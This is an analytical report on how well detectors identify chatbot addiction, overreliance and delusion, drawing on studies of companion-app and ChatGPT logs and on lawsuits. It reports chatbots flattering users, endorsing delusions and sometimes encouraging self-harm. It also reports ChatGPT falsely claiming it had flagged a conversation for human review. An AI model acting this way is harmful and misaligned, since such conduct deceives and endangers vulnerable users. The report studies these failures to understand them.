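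The correlation for frequency is much higher than any in the OpenAI and MIT trial, but it probably overstates how useful frequency would be in practice. Participants reported both their use and their dependence, and many considered constant use part of dependence, so the two answers were bound to agree to some extent. Dependence was also very common in the sample, at about one in four. Assuming a correlation of this size and bell-curve distributions, if a rule flagged the most frequent quarter of users in such a sample, about half of those flagged would be dependent. If the rule had the same false positive and false negative rates in a population where one user in 1,000 was dependent, about 0.3% of those flagged would be dependent.

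### Three types of chatbot addiction

People may become dependent on chatbots for different reasons, and each reason could produce different signals. In *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*, Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026) analysed 334 Reddit entries in which users described their own addictive use, and could assign 224 to one of three types. The percentages in the table cover only entries that mentioned at least one symptom.

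| Type | Entries | Main attraction | Conflict with daily life | Difficulty managing emotions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Escapist roleplay | 125 | Fictional worlds and characters | 34% | 17% |
| Pseudosocial companion | 86 | A bond with the chatbot as friend, partner or confidant | 33% | 36% |
| Epistemic rabbit hole | 13 | The pursuit of knowledge | 67% | 22% |

The last row's percentages represent only nine people, so the high figure for conflict may be due to chance. In the first two rows, which are more informative, people absorbed in roleplay reported conflict with schoolwork and other duties about as often as those attached to a companion, but they had less trouble managing their emotions. One roleplayer described spending all day on characters and stories at the expense of schoolwork. A detector that ignores fiction could miss the largest group in this sample, but counting fiction would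 flag many people who merely enjoy writing.

Romantic language may also be a poor guide to harm. *Frictionless Love* (Agarwal, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) extracted 8,207 descriptions of interactions with AI companions from 248,830 posts in seven Reddit communities. It sorted the companions into ten roles, such as soulmate, coach and guardian, and looked for signs of addiction in what users wrote. Damage to relationships and personal goals came up more often with coaches (25%) and guardians (19%) than with romantic partners. Romantic partners were more often associated with efforts to regulate mood (38%) and with strong attachment (15%).

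Both studies use posts by people who chose to write publicly about their chatbots, and Agarwal and colleagues inferred signs of addiction from the posts without diagnosing anyone. The posts can reveal types of problems that a detector might miss, but not how common each type is or which words in a private conversation would indicate it.

### The objection that addiction scales turn ordinary use into illness

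Some psychologists doubt that chatbot addiction is a useful concept. Ciudad-Fernández, von Hammerstein and Billieux made this case in a 2025 paper, which Milton and colleagues and Shen and colleagues both cite. As these two studies describe it, the objection is that researchers have adapted criteria for drug addiction to everyday behaviour without enough evidence that users suffer serious consequences or lose the ability to function.

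The common criteria make it easy to label an enthusiast as an addict. In the widely used model by the psychologist Mark Griffiths, the signs of addiction include salience (an activity dominates someone's thoughts) and mood modification (it changes how they feel). Both could apply to a student in the week before an exam or to anyone with an absorbing hobby. Salience was the most common symptom in the Reddit entries. Among entries with any symptom, it appeared in 55%, and conflict with other parts of life appeared in 32%.

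Shen and colleagues reply that leaving real problems undiagnosed is also harmful, and some of their entries are hard to dismiss as enthusiasm. One user kept deleting and reinstalling the app, no longer enjoyed anything else, and felt chest pain when doing other things. Such cases are good evidence that some people are in serious trouble, but they don't validate a questionnaire that gives points for frequent use.

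The World Health Organization's definition of gaming disorder requires impaired control, giving gaming growing priority over other interests and daily activities, and continued play despite negative consequences, typically over 12 months. An average score on a chatbot scale requires none of these, and a 28-day trial is too short to apply them. A company that used a similar standard for chatbots would flag fewer people who are merely enthusiastic, but it would need to know about consequences that usage logs do not record and that many users never mention in their conversations.

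## Detectors of overreliance tested on Replika and Character.AI conversations

Nguyen and colleagues tested detection more directly than any of the studies above. They read people's conversations with Replika and Character.AI, labelled each user message that showed a sign of emotional overreliance or relational harm, and checked whether language models could find the same signs of overreliance.

### The donated conversations

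The conversations come from an earlier survey of 303 American adults who used one of the two apps, reported in *How AI Companionship Develops* (Hwang, Li and colleagues, 2025). Participants received $5 for answering questions and another $15 for sharing a chat history. Of the 167 people who shared something, 37 sent only screenshots. Nguyen and colleagues started with the 155 transcripts from the other 130 people and removed 41 that were purely role-play, leaving 114 transcripts from 110 people, with 12,726 user messages.

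People who will sell their chat history may have less to hide than those who won't. Many of the records also seem to be short. Among the 63 people whose files had usable dates, the median history covered about two and a half hours, although the mean was 92 days. Hwang and colleagues also report that 139 donors had records covering more than a month, which is hard to reconcile with that median, so the dates may be incomplete. If the histories are that short, many can't show a habit that develops over weeks.

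### Fourteen behaviours and 35 harms

Nguyen and colleagues drew up a list of 14 behaviours from 44 published papers on people's reliance on chatbots. The table gives each behaviour and how often it appeared.

| Behaviour | What the user does | Messages | Conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing private life | Discloses personal matters such as family conflict, health or money | 608 | 35 |
| Genuine companion | Treats the chatbot as a friend or partner, or as having experiences of its own | 457 | 58 |
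| Parasocial trust | Treats its personal advice as credible | 201 | 22 |
| Emotional dependence | Relies on it for comfort or calm | 178 | 16 |
| Emotional deference | Lets it judge their feelings or guide important personal decisions | 87 | 13 |
| Role adherence distress | Gets upset when it steps out of its expected role | 42 | 8 |
| Emotional contagion | Takes on a mood from its words | 32 | 9 |
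| Attachment distress | Fears losing it or finding it changed | 27 | 2 |
| Identity integration | Describes it as part of who they are | 26 | 3 |
| Distress after conflict | Feels hurt or rejected by it | 24 | 6 |
| Exclusivity claims | Says that it understands or supports them as no person does | 16 | 5 |
| Feeling less alone | Says that it fills a gap left by other people | 7 | 4 |
| No need to talk to others | Says that they now want less human company | 5 | 5 |
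| Compulsive return | Keeps coming back despite trying to stop | 1 | 1 |

At least one behaviour appeared in 72 of the 114 conversations (63.2%), but this does not mean that the same share of users were overreliant. The two most common behaviours account for 62% of the labels, and both are closer to emotional reliance or attachment than to overreliance. One user received the "genuine companion" label for asking a chatbot for a story about its life as a spy. Nguyen and colleagues say that no single behaviour establishes dependence or harm.

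The behaviours were also concentrated in a few conversations. The median of the 72 conversations had four labelled messages, while five conversations held 60.7% of all labelled messages. A detector's measured accuracy can therefore depend heavily on how a few people write.

The separate list of 35 harms covers harm to the user (such as distress or loss of autonomy), to particular relationships (such as eroded trust) and to the user's wider social life (such as isolation or divorce). Coders applied a harm label only if the conversation linked the harm to the chatbot. They found harm in 12 conversations (10.5%). Negative emotions were the most common kind, and 13 of the 35, including depression and isolation, never appeared.

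It can be hard to judge whether a chatbot caused a user's distress. One chatbot encouraged a woman to see a therapist. This reminded her that she couldn't afford one, and she wrote that she was starting to hate herself. The researchers describe this as a harm that arose in the relationship, but she might have replied the same way to a friend who gave the same sensible advice.

Three to five coders read each conversation independently before discussing their labels. Their median agreement, where 1 is perfect, was 0.73 for the behaviours and 0.78 for the harms, far above the Dutch specialists' 0.07 for neglect. Agreement was lowest for compulsive return, at 0.53. The paper also reports raw agreement of 56% for that behaviour. A score of 0.53 would require higher raw agreement if both figures described the same yes-or-no decisions, so they were probably calculated on different sets of messages.

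Good agreement shows that the coders read the text in the same way, but they could all have been wrong about the user. Hwang and colleagues had asked the same people how much they thought about their companion, whether they felt a growing urge to use it, and whether they would be restless without it. Nguyen and colleagues could have checked their labels against these answers, but they report no such comparison.

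### Flagging every conversation that shows a behaviour

A company that flagged every conversation with at least one of the 14 behaviours would have flagged 72 conversations, including between seven and 12 of the 12 with harm. Nguyen and colleagues do not report the exact number, but their case descriptions link at least seven of the 12 people to one of the behaviours.

| | If all 12 harm conversations are among the 72 | If only seven are |
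|---|---|---|
| Harm found | 12 | 7 |
| Harm missed | 0 | 5 |
| False alarms | 60 | 65 |
| Share of flags that are right | 17% | 10% |

Even in the best case, only one flag in six would be right. In the worst case, 10% would be right, which is no better than picking conversations at random. The worst case is plausible because one of the 12 people had only a brief chat in which a joke fell flat and the user turned down the chatbot's offer of friendship, which hardly looks like overreliance.

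The best case is also weak compared with the tests described earlier. Its likelihood ratio is 1.7, while the Allegheny tool's is 3.4. If one user in 1,000 were harmed, about 0.2% of such flags would be correct.

Flagging only certain behaviours would work better. Emotional deference appeared in 13 conversations, and the case descriptions link it to harm in at least four of them, so at least 31% of flags based on deference alone would be right. For emotional dependence, the figure is at least 25%. The label counts also support this, since harm accompanied deference 20 times in 87 messages but the sharing of private life only 26 times in 608.

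These differences result partly from the definitions. The list of harms includes "dependency" on the chatbot, which means much the same as the behaviour called emotional dependence. Dependency was the harm in 11 of the 25 times that emotional dependence appeared with a harm. To test whether overreliance leads to harm, a study would have to exclude such categories from the harms.

### How well language models found the behaviours

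Nguyen and colleagues built a separate detector for each behaviour. They used three models whose weights anyone can download, Gemma 4, Kimi 2.6 and GLM 4.7, and ran them locally so that the conversations never went to an outside company. For each message, the model received a written definition of the behaviour and up to five messages on either side, and classified the message as showing the behaviour or not. The researchers tried this with and without worked examples and with and without step-by-step reasoning, and also tried a majority vote of the three models.

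They scored the detectors by F1, which combines positive predictive value and sensitivity. Machine-learning researchers call these precision and recall. With precision P and recall R,

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

F1 is high only when precision and recall are both high. A detector with 90% precision and 10% recall has an F1 of 0.18, even though the ordinary average of the two is 50%. Nguyen and colleagues considered a detector satisfactory if its F1 was at least 0.70 and the average of its F1 scores for "yes" and "no" was at least 0.80. They chose these thresholds themselves because they knew of no established standard for the task.

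Twelve of the 14 behaviours had at least one satisfactory detector, with best scores ranging from 0.70 for "genuine companion" to 1.00 for "feeling less alone". No detector found the collection's one example of "compulsive return" or any of its five examples of "no need to talk to others". This gap is serious because both behaviours are close to the core of what Nguyen and colleagues mean by overreliance.

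The best scores are probably too high, because the researchers tested 24 combinations of model and method for each behaviour and reported the best one's score on the same messages they had used to pick it. Of the 24 detectors of feeling less alone, three were perfect and 16 found no real examples. All 24 had a recall of 0%, 50% or 100%, which suggests that the test contained only two real examples. With so many attempts and so few examples, a perfect score could easily be luck.

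### From the test mix to natural frequencies

Each test contained one message that showed the behaviour for every four that did not. This fixed ratio let the researchers compare detectors of common and rare behaviours fairly. But the behaviours are much rarer in real conversations, so Nguyen and colleagues warn that a detector's precision in the test is a poor guide to its precision in use.

Its false-alarm rate is easier to carry over. Take a detector with 90% precision and 90% recall in the test, and suppose the test contains 100 real examples and 400 other messages. The detector finds 90 of the examples. If these are 90% of its flags, it must also have raised ten false alarms, and ten out of 400 is a false-alarm rate of 2.5%. In general, with four negatives for every positive,

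false-alarm rate = R(1 − P) / 4P.

Only 16 of the 12,726 user messages claim exclusivity. If this detector were run on all the messages, it would find about 14 of the 16 and wrongly flag about 318 others, so its precision would fall from 90% to about 4%. The table repeats the calculation for other behaviours.

| Behaviour | Real examples | Precision at a 2.5% false-alarm rate | Precision if all errors fall on hard negatives |
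|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing private life | 608 | 64% | 95% |
| Genuine companion | 457 | 57% | 91% |
| Emotional deference | 87 | 20% | 58% |
| Exclusivity claims | 16 | 4% | 19% |

These figures only illustrate the size of the problem. The third column is probably pessimistic, because Nguyen and colleagues deliberately made half of the test's negatives hard by choosing messages that showed one of the other 13 behaviours. Such messages make up less than a tenth of real messages. The last column assumes that the detector makes all its mistakes on these hard messages and none on ordinary ones. The true figure for a detector this good should lie between the two columns.

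Some of the real detectors performed worse than this. The best detector for "sharing private life" had 79% precision and 91% recall in the test. The same conversion, assuming a single false-alarm rate for all messages, gives a precision of about 44%. The best detector for "genuine companion" had 63% precision and 79% recall, and its converted precision is about 20%.

The best detector of exclusivity claims did better than the illustration, raising no false alarms. But its recall figures suggest that the test contained about 12 real examples, and so no more than about 240 negatives across its five versions. Zero errors in 240 messages is compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to 1.2%, at which only about one in 12 of the detector's flags in the full collection would be correct. The test is too small to show whether this detector is excellent or nearly useless.

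All these calculations concern companion apps. The behaviours would be rarer on a general-purpose chatbot, where most messages are about work or homework, so precision would be even lower.

### Acting on patterns instead of single signals

Nguyen and colleagues recommend that companies watch for behaviours that recur and combine over time, rather than act on single messages, and match the response to the behaviour. If a user keeps asking a chatbot to settle emotional questions, the chatbot could ask for the user's own view before giving one. If a user begins to treat it as their only support, it could encourage them to think of other sources of support. More intrusive responses should require stronger evidence, and a detector alone should never justify a drastic one.

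Requiring several flagged messages before flagging a user should remove many false alarms. If a detector has a 2.5% false-alarm rate and 90% recall, and its errors are independent, a user who never shows the behaviour has a 40% chance of at least one false flag in 20 messages, but only about a 1% chance of three or more. A user who shows it in a quarter of their 20 messages still has about a 90% chance of three or more flags. The rule has to count flags within a fixed number of messages or use the share of messages flagged, since anyone who writes for long enough will get three false flags. In practice the gain would be smaller, because errors on one person's messages tend to cluster.

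Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *The Rise of AI Companions*, surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI. Users who disclosed more about themselves reported lower well-being if they used it mainly for companionship, but slightly higher well-being otherwise. This suggests that disclosure, the most common behaviour on Nguyen and colleagues' list, may be a warning sign when combined with companionship use and harmless in other cases.

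The evidence is not strong, however. When Zhang and colleagues identified companionship from the words people used to describe their chatbot, rather than from their stated main purpose, the difference was no longer statistically significant. They also surveyed everyone only once, so they cannot rule out that people who already felt bad both sought company and confided more.

Nguyen and colleagues' own case for patterns has a larger weakness. They looked closely at the 12 conversations with harm and noticed that behaviours such as dependence and deference often occurred together, but they did not look as closely at the 60 or more conversations that showed such a behaviour without harm. If these combinations are just as common in those conversations, they are no use as warning signs.

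Twelve cases are also far too few to find out which combinations matter. Fourteen behaviours can form 91 pairs, and there are more possible patterns once frequency and order are considered. Nguyen and colleagues call for studies that follow users over time to test whether recurring patterns predict harm. Until someone runs such a study, the proposal is a reasonable hypothesis that supports only the mild responses they suggest. If a fifth of flags for deference were right, a chatbot would unnecessarily ask four people for their own opinion for each one who needed the question, which seems a minor inconvenience.

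The greater harm may be to privacy. To find a pattern, a company has to keep a running record of the most intimate things each user has said. Nguyen and colleagues warn that this record could become a form of surveillance, or that the company could use it to keep people on the app longer.

### Role-play looks like the pattern

Requiring a pattern does little to prevent false alarms caused by fiction. Someone who writes a long romance with a chatbot may declare love, demand loyalty and grieve over separations every night for months. *Beyond Her* (2026), a study of role-play with AI companions, lists expressions of attachment and exclusivity among the typical cues of the romantic-companion role. A detector that requires several behaviours to recur together would be more likely to flag this user than to flag someone who says once, plainly, that they have stopped seeing their friends.

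Role-play is also very common. Zhang and colleagues found romantic or intimate role-play in 68% of the 4,664 chat sessions donated by 237 of the people they surveyed. Even among donors who said they used Character.AI mainly for entertainment, 79% had explored romance with a chatbot.

Nguyen and colleagues removed the pure role-play by hand. A company with millions of users would have to automate this step, and the study did not test whether that is possible. Some fiction also remained. The descriptions of five of the 12 people with harm mention role-play, fantasy or an imagined scenario, and one conversation centres on a fictional breakup. It is difficult to tell how much of the jealousy in such a conversation is the user's own.

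A detector that ignored fiction altogether would miss people like the escapist role-players Shen and colleagues found on Reddit. Some of those users were also attached to their chatbots, and the researchers counted them as role-players if they wrote mainly about making the chatbots part of stories. A company could try to settle doubtful cases by asking users whether they are speaking for themselves or for a character.

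### Harm that users do not write about

Compulsive return appeared in only one of 12,726 messages, whereas 23% of Shen and colleagues' Reddit entries that mentioned any symptom described failed attempts to cut down. The two groups are not comparable, because the Reddit users had chosen to write about addiction, but people may also be more likely to mention such failures on a forum than to the chatbot they are trying to leave. Nguyen and colleagues suggest looking for compulsive use in usage records and users' own reports. Deleting and reopening an account every week may be a better sign of compulsive use than anything in the user's messages to the chatbot.

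Isolation may be equally hard to see. It never appeared as a harm in the 114 conversations, but a longer study of Character.AI users found signs of it. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 users, then surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. People who were using chatbots more intensively at the second survey spent less time with others in person, and those who spent less time with others had lower well-being. Once the researchers controlled for this later use, they found no clear association between how much people had used chatbots at the start and their well-being.

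This somewhat supports watching for lasting patterns, but the effects are small. The link between intensive use and time with other people was −0.17 on a standardised scale, too weak to pick out individuals. The researchers asked about time with other people only in the second survey, so they can't tell whether chatbots displaced friends or people with few friends turned to chatbots. And 63% of the original participants did not return, and the most intensive users were among the most likely to drop out.

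If chatbots do displace human company, a user might chat cheerfully every evening and never mention the friends they no longer see. A detector would miss this, and so would the people who label conversations for it.

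## Chat records of people who came to harm

Few of the people who donated conversations to Nguyen and colleagues had come to visible harm. Other researchers have studied people whose chatbot use ended badly, searching their chat records for signs that someone could have noticed at the time.

### Nineteen users with delusions

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examined 391,562 messages from 19 people who reported, or whose families reported, that a chatbot, usually ChatGPT, had harmed them psychologically. The researchers found them through a survey, journalists and the Human Line Project, a support group for people harmed by chatbots. One participant believed they had invented a way to see into the future and decided to notify space agencies. Another planned a wedding with a character the chatbot was playing. A third died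 by suicide while messaging a chatbot.

After reading the logs, the researchers wrote 28 codes, each describing something a user or chatbot might do in a message. A language model then read every message, along with the three before it, and scored how well each code fitted from 0 to 10. A score of at least 7 counted as a match, though some codes required at least 9. The table shows 11 of the codes. The shares are averages across participants, because one person wrote or received 31% of all the messages. The last column shows how many of the model's matches people confirmed. They checked every match for suicidal and violent thoughts, and a sample of matches for the other codes.

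| Code | Share of messages | Participants with five or more | Matches confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| User expresses delusional thinking | 15.5% | 18 | 8 of 12 |
| User treats the chatbot as sentient | 20.6% | 19 | 7 of 12 |
| User expresses friendship for it | 21.6% | 19 | 5 of 12 |
| User expresses romantic interest in it | 5.8% | 15 | 9 of 12 |
| User says they feel isolated | 1.6% | 16 | 9 of 10 |
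| User has thoughts of suicide or self-harm | under 0.1% | 3 | 69 of 81 |
| User has thoughts of violence | 0.1% | 2 | 82 of 133 |
| Chatbot praises or encourages the user | 65.0% | 19 | 15 of 18 |
| Chatbot attributes grand significance to the user or their ideas | 37.5% | 19 | 4 of 13 |
| Chatbot endorses a delusion | 29.4% | 19 | 9 of 12 |
| Chatbot claims or implies that it is sentient | 21.2% | 18 | 13 of 14 |

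Moore and colleagues report that more than 80% of the chatbots' messages flattered or agreed with the user in some way, although a caption in their paper gives the figure as more than 70%. Both figures include messages that only restated what the user had said, which a good listener might also do.

The signs that most clearly warrant help were rare. Only three participants expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm in five or more messages, and two expressed thoughts of violence that often. A system that flagged people only after five messages of either kind would have missed at least 14 of the 19 participants. Signs of delusion and affection were far more common, but they are harder to distinguish from science fiction, religious belief or a joke. One participant began by writing fiction with the chatbot and came to believe that it was a sentient version of one of the characters.

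### How well the language model agreed with people

To test the language model, Moore and colleagues labelled 560 messages themselves, with three people rating each one, and took the majority's answer as the reference standard. They measured agreement by kappa, which allows for the agreement that raters would reach by chance. If the observed share of agreement is A and the share expected by chance is E,

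kappa = (A − E) / (1 − E).

The model's labels matched the majority's on 77.9% of the messages. The model labelled 53% of them "yes" and the majority labelled 34% "yes", so random labelling at those rates would produce about 49% agreement. Correcting for this chance agreement gives a kappa of 0.566. The human raters' agreement with one another, measured by a version of kappa for three or more raters, was 0.613. The model was therefore nearly as consistent with the human raters as they were with one another, but neither figure is high. On whether the chatbot had attributed grand significance to the user, kappa among the human raters was only 0.17, so the 37.5% in the table is very uncertain.

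Half of the 560 messages were ones the model had already matched to a code. The other half were chosen at random from the logs and are a better guide to how the model would perform in use. Among these 280 messages, people found 25 real examples. The model found 19 of them but wrongly matched 30 other messages, so only 39% of its matches were right. These logs came from people with delusions, whose chats often contain such behaviour. Moore and colleagues recommend using the tool only for broad statistics or to select messages for people to read.

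### Why harmed users alone cannot show specificity

Everyone in this study had been harmed, so it cannot measure specificity. All 19 participants treated the chatbot as sentient at least five times, but the logs do not show how common this is among unharmed users. Suppose every harmed user does this and one user in 1,000 is harmed. If 1% of unharmed users also do it, about 9% of the people flagged would be real cases. If half of unharmed users do it, about 0.2% would be.

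The logs also don't provide a reliable estimate of sensitivity, the share of harmful relationships that the codes would flag. The researchers excluded logs that showed no evidence of delusions as defined by their own codes, so the codes were bound to fit the remaining logs. The sample may also miss people who quietly drifted away from their friends, since they might never have joined a support group or answered the survey.

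Moore and colleagues do not propose using the codes to tell delusional chat logs from others, because several of the behaviours also occur in ordinary conversations.

### Later studies and their comparison groups

Some later studies rely on similar volunteers. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) again uses logs from 19 people, found through the Human Line Project and media contacts. In *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (2026), Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues had clinicians code 185 reports of harm sent to the Human Line Project. The clinicians found delusions in 55% of the reports, but agreement between coders was only moderate (kappa = 0.52). Only 42 reports mentioned intensive use, though people may have left it out of others. Morrin and colleagues say their results are preliminary and do not show how common such harm is.

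Three other studies include a comparison, but none compares the private chats of harmed and unharmed users. *AI Psychosis* (2026) trained a classifier on 1,500 Reddit posts from forums where delusion-related language is common and 1,500 from other forums. On posts held back for testing, its precision was 94% and its recall 88%. The published figures imply that it wrongly flags about 2% to 6% of ordinary posts. If one post in 1,000 were delusional, only about 1.5% to 4% of its flags would be right. The labels are also uncertain because they depend on which forum each post appeared in. Two people who read 100 of the posts agreed with the labels 80% of the time.

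*Lost in Delusion* (2026) compares simulated users who are distressed with others who are also deluded. The deluded users addressed the chatbot as "you" much more often and used more religious language and more words expressing certainty. These could be useful signals, but the messages came from a language model that was told to express a delusional belief, and real people may write differently.

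*Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* draws on clinicians' notes from Vanderbilt University Medical Center. The researchers searched for patients with a psychotic disorder whose records mentioned AI, then separated those whose psychosis had worsened with chatbot use from those who used chatbots for neutral purposes, such as finding recipes. The second group provides a comparison, but the notes can't show which messages would distinguish the two groups, and every patient already had a diagnosis.

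A more useful study would apply the 28 codes to the logs of people who are well but talk to chatbots as much as the harmed users did, and about similar things. It would need many amateur physicists, novelists and people with unusual religious beliefs, since a detector is most likely to flag them by mistake. An easier option would be to compare harmed users' conversations with their own earlier ones.

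### Allan Brooks and the flags on ChatGPT's messages

Allan Brooks, a Canadian who is suing OpenAI, would suit such a comparison. According to his *Amended Complaint* (2025), he used ChatGPT for emails and other everyday tasks for nearly two years without problems. Then, over about a month in spring 2025, ChatGPT persuaded him that he had discovered critical weaknesses in the internet and that the fate of the world depended on him.

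Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, analysed the transcripts with Brooks's permission and described the case in a blog post, *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*. The transcripts run to more than a million words (Adler, 2025). He applied some of the classifiers that OpenAI had published as part of its research with MIT. In one sample of 200 messages, more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages showed "unwavering agreement" with Brooks, according to *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT's delusional spirals*. Futurism reports that more than 90% affirmed his uniqueness.

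These flags fell on ChatGPT's messages, not on Brooks's. The classifiers did not find that he was deluded, dependent or in danger.

The rates are striking, but there is nothing to compare them with. If the same classifiers flagged 80% of ChatGPT's replies to contented users, the rates would reveal little about Brooks. Running the classifiers on his chats from the two earlier years would help, but it could not fully separate a change in Brooks from a change in ChatGPT. As Morrin and colleagues point out, OpenAI acknowledged in April 2025 that an update had made GPT-4o excessively sycophantic.

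### Looking for bad behaviour by the chatbot

Adler's approach suggests that a company could look for bad behaviour by its own chatbot instead of trying to diagnose its users. A false alarm would do little damage if the company responded by generating a new reply or switching to a more cautious model, and nobody would have to tell a user, or the user's parents, that a program suspected a mental illness.

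*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) used this approach to compare models on 589 stretches of conversation from 18 people in the same collection of logs. At each point where the original chatbot had replied, a newer model wrote its own reply, and a language model scored that reply on 16 codes for chatbot behaviour. On the codes for delusional content, the original replies had an average rate of 86.2%, compared with 50.3% for GPT-4o when the researchers ran it again and 15.6% for the newer GPT-5.4. Every model they tested still showed some of the behaviours.

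The researchers had chosen stretches in which the original chatbot behaved badly, so a second attempt was likely to look better, and the fall from 86.2% to 50.3% does not mean that GPT-4o had improved. But the difference between GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 on the same conversations suggests that companies can reduce this behaviour without knowing which users are vulnerable.

Tests on short excerpts may understate the risk. When researchers added 350 earlier messages to the conversation, the rate at which chatbots failed to discourage self-harm after a user expressed suicidal thoughts rose from 30.0% to 41.1%.

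Detectors of bad behaviour may also need to be replaced often. *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy* (2026) reports that detectors became much less accurate on replies from models that were not in their training data. A company that releases a new model every few months would have to check its detector each time.

Fiction also causes difficulty for detectors of the chatbot's behaviour, because judging a reply requires some judgement about the user. A declaration of love may be harmless in a story but damaging to someone who believes it, and the code for endorsing delusions applies only when the belief seems genuine. In *DelusionEval*, one model often justified its harmful replies in its written reasoning by treating the conversation as role-play or creative writing.

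Moore and colleagues suggest avoiding some of these judgements with a rule that general-purpose chatbots should not claim to be sentient or express romantic interest. They recognise that this would rule out some safe uses, such as writing stories, but point to the participant whose delusion began with fiction. One case shows that the danger exists, but not whether it justifies restricting everyone who writes romance with a chatbot.

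Even a perfect detector of bad replies would not identify the people who need help, because many users receive flattery without being harmed, and others may return compulsively to a chatbot whose replies are all sensible. The company would also have to scan private conversations. Stanford's AI institute, HAI, reports that the researchers see privacy as a possible obstacle to such filters.

### The flagged messages in Raine v. OpenAI

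Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August. According to Tech Policy Press, they allege that OpenAI's moderation software flagged 377 messages for self-harm content, 181 of them with more than 50% confidence and 23 with more than 90%. They also say that Adam mentioned suicide 213 times and ChatGPT 1,275 times.

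The parents argue that OpenAI's systems "tracked but never stopped" their son's decline, Courthouse News reports. But they also say that the last image he sent scored 0% for self-harm risk. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* reports their allegation that OpenAI had technology that could stop dangerous conversations or send messages to human reviewers. The parents say that OpenAI used it to block requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm.

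In October 2025 the parents amended their complaint to accuse OpenAI of intentional misconduct. *Raine v. OpenAI* (2025), a summary from their side, alleges that the company twice removed suicide-prevention safeguards to increase engagement.

OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. In its court filing, described in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), the company says that ChatGPT directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he told the chatbot his suicidal thoughts had recurred for several years before he used it. OpenAI also told PolitiFact that the lawsuit quotes selected parts of chats that need more context. The company gave the court the full transcripts under seal, so outsiders can't check how the flagged messages read in context.

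The case, in San Francisco Superior Court, appears to be undecided. Many others have followed. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes eight new complaints from state attorneys general and five from private plaintiffs.

### Failure to detect and failure to act

If the parents' figures are right, OpenAI's software detected many signs of danger, and the main failure was that nobody acted on them. A more accurate classifier would not have helped unless a person or an automatic rule responded to its flags. But the 0% score for the last image would be a failure of detection.

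Brooks's case includes a plainer failure to act. When he realised what had happened, he asked ChatGPT to report it to OpenAI. ChatGPT replied that it had marked the conversation for human review, which it could not do. He then wrote to OpenAI's support team and described a severe psychological impact, a signal anyone could notice without a classifier. According to Adler, the team's first personal reply explained how to change the name ChatGPT called him, and the next was a generic message about the chatbot's errors. Adler sympathises with the support staff, who receive an enormous number of messages and often lack the training to handle a crisis.

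In the Raine case, OpenAI argues that ChatGPT did act, by repeatedly telling Adam to seek help. But if he remained in danger after dozens of such messages, that was a reason to try something else. Moore and colleagues, many of whose participants went through repeated crises while using a chatbot, similarly suggest that crisis responders could read flagged chats and join the conversation. In the participants' logs, the chatbot discouraged self-harm or referred the user to help after only 56% of messages that expressed suicidal thoughts, and it encouraged or assisted self-harm after 10%.

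Human review would be expensive on a service as large as ChatGPT. By OpenAI's estimates of October 2025, about 9 million messages a week contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. Reading them all at one minute each would take 150,000 hours, or a full working week for 3,750 people. Reviewing only the highest-scoring messages would cost much less. In Adam's case, a threshold of 90% would have sent a reviewer 23 messages instead of 377, and 23 should still have been enough to bring him to someone's attention. OpenAI has not published how many other users would reach that threshold, so it is hard to say how practical this rule would be.

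### How hindsight makes signals look clearer

A reviewer at the time would have seen Adam's 377 flags among those of many other users, most of whom would not die, so the warning would have been less clear than it looks in hindsight. Fortune (2025) reports that Adam allegedly began telling ChatGPT about suicidal thoughts in December. If most of the flags came after that, he averaged more than 20 a week. OpenAI's later estimates imply an average of seven or eight flagged messages a week for each user who shows explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The two counts may use different definitions, so the comparison is rough. It suggests that Adam had more flags than the average flagged user, but it doesn't show how many of the other 1.2 million had as many as he did. Reasoning backwards from a death can also lead to the mistake that Meehl and Rosen noticed, of confusing a sign's sensitivity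 with its predictive value.

Knowing the outcome also changes how people read ambiguous messages. One participant in the study by Moore and colleagues thanked the chatbot for being "the best mental lab partner a monkey could ask for". Readers would take this as a joke if it came from a cheerful student. Hindsight also shaped the codes, because the researchers wrote them after reading the logs of people they already knew had been harmed.

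The excuse that warning signs are clear only in hindsight is much weaker when the messages are explicit. Adam's parents allege that he told ChatGPT about several suicide attempts, which would be alarming whatever happened next. Hindsight matters more in recognising dependence and delusion, because the early signs may be affection, enthusiasm or long hours of use.

Researchers could test how much of the danger was visible by hiding the outcomes from reviewers. They could mix the records of harmed users with those of unharmed users who had sent similar messages, cut each record off at a random date, and ask the reviewers which users they would have contacted. Companies hold the records needed for this test. Moore and colleagues have asked them to share anonymised data with independent researchers, including borderline cases in which nobody reported harm.

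## What parents, friends and clinicians can see

People close to a user can notice changes that never appear in a chat log, such as when a teenager drops a sport or a patient stops sleeping. Several organisations publish lists of warning signs, mostly for parents.

### Published lists of warning signs

The American Psychological Association's *Health Advisory on the Use of Generative AI Chatbots and Wellness Applications* (2025) lists one set of signs for parents and another for users to watch for in themselves. *Parents' Ultimate Guide to AI Companions and Relationships*, from Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that advises families, has the longest list, with nine signs of unhealthy attachment or risky use and six more that call for action. The Commonwealth of Pennsylvania's *AI Companions*, a page for parents and guardians, gives five signs. The table shows the signs that recur,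 and "for users" marks those that the advisory addresses to users.

| Sign | American Psychological Association | Common Sense Media | Commonwealth of Pennsylvania |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal from other people | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Changes in mood | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Giving up hobbies or usual activities | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Preferring the chatbot to people | For users | Yes | Yes |
| Changes in sleep | Yes | Yes | No |
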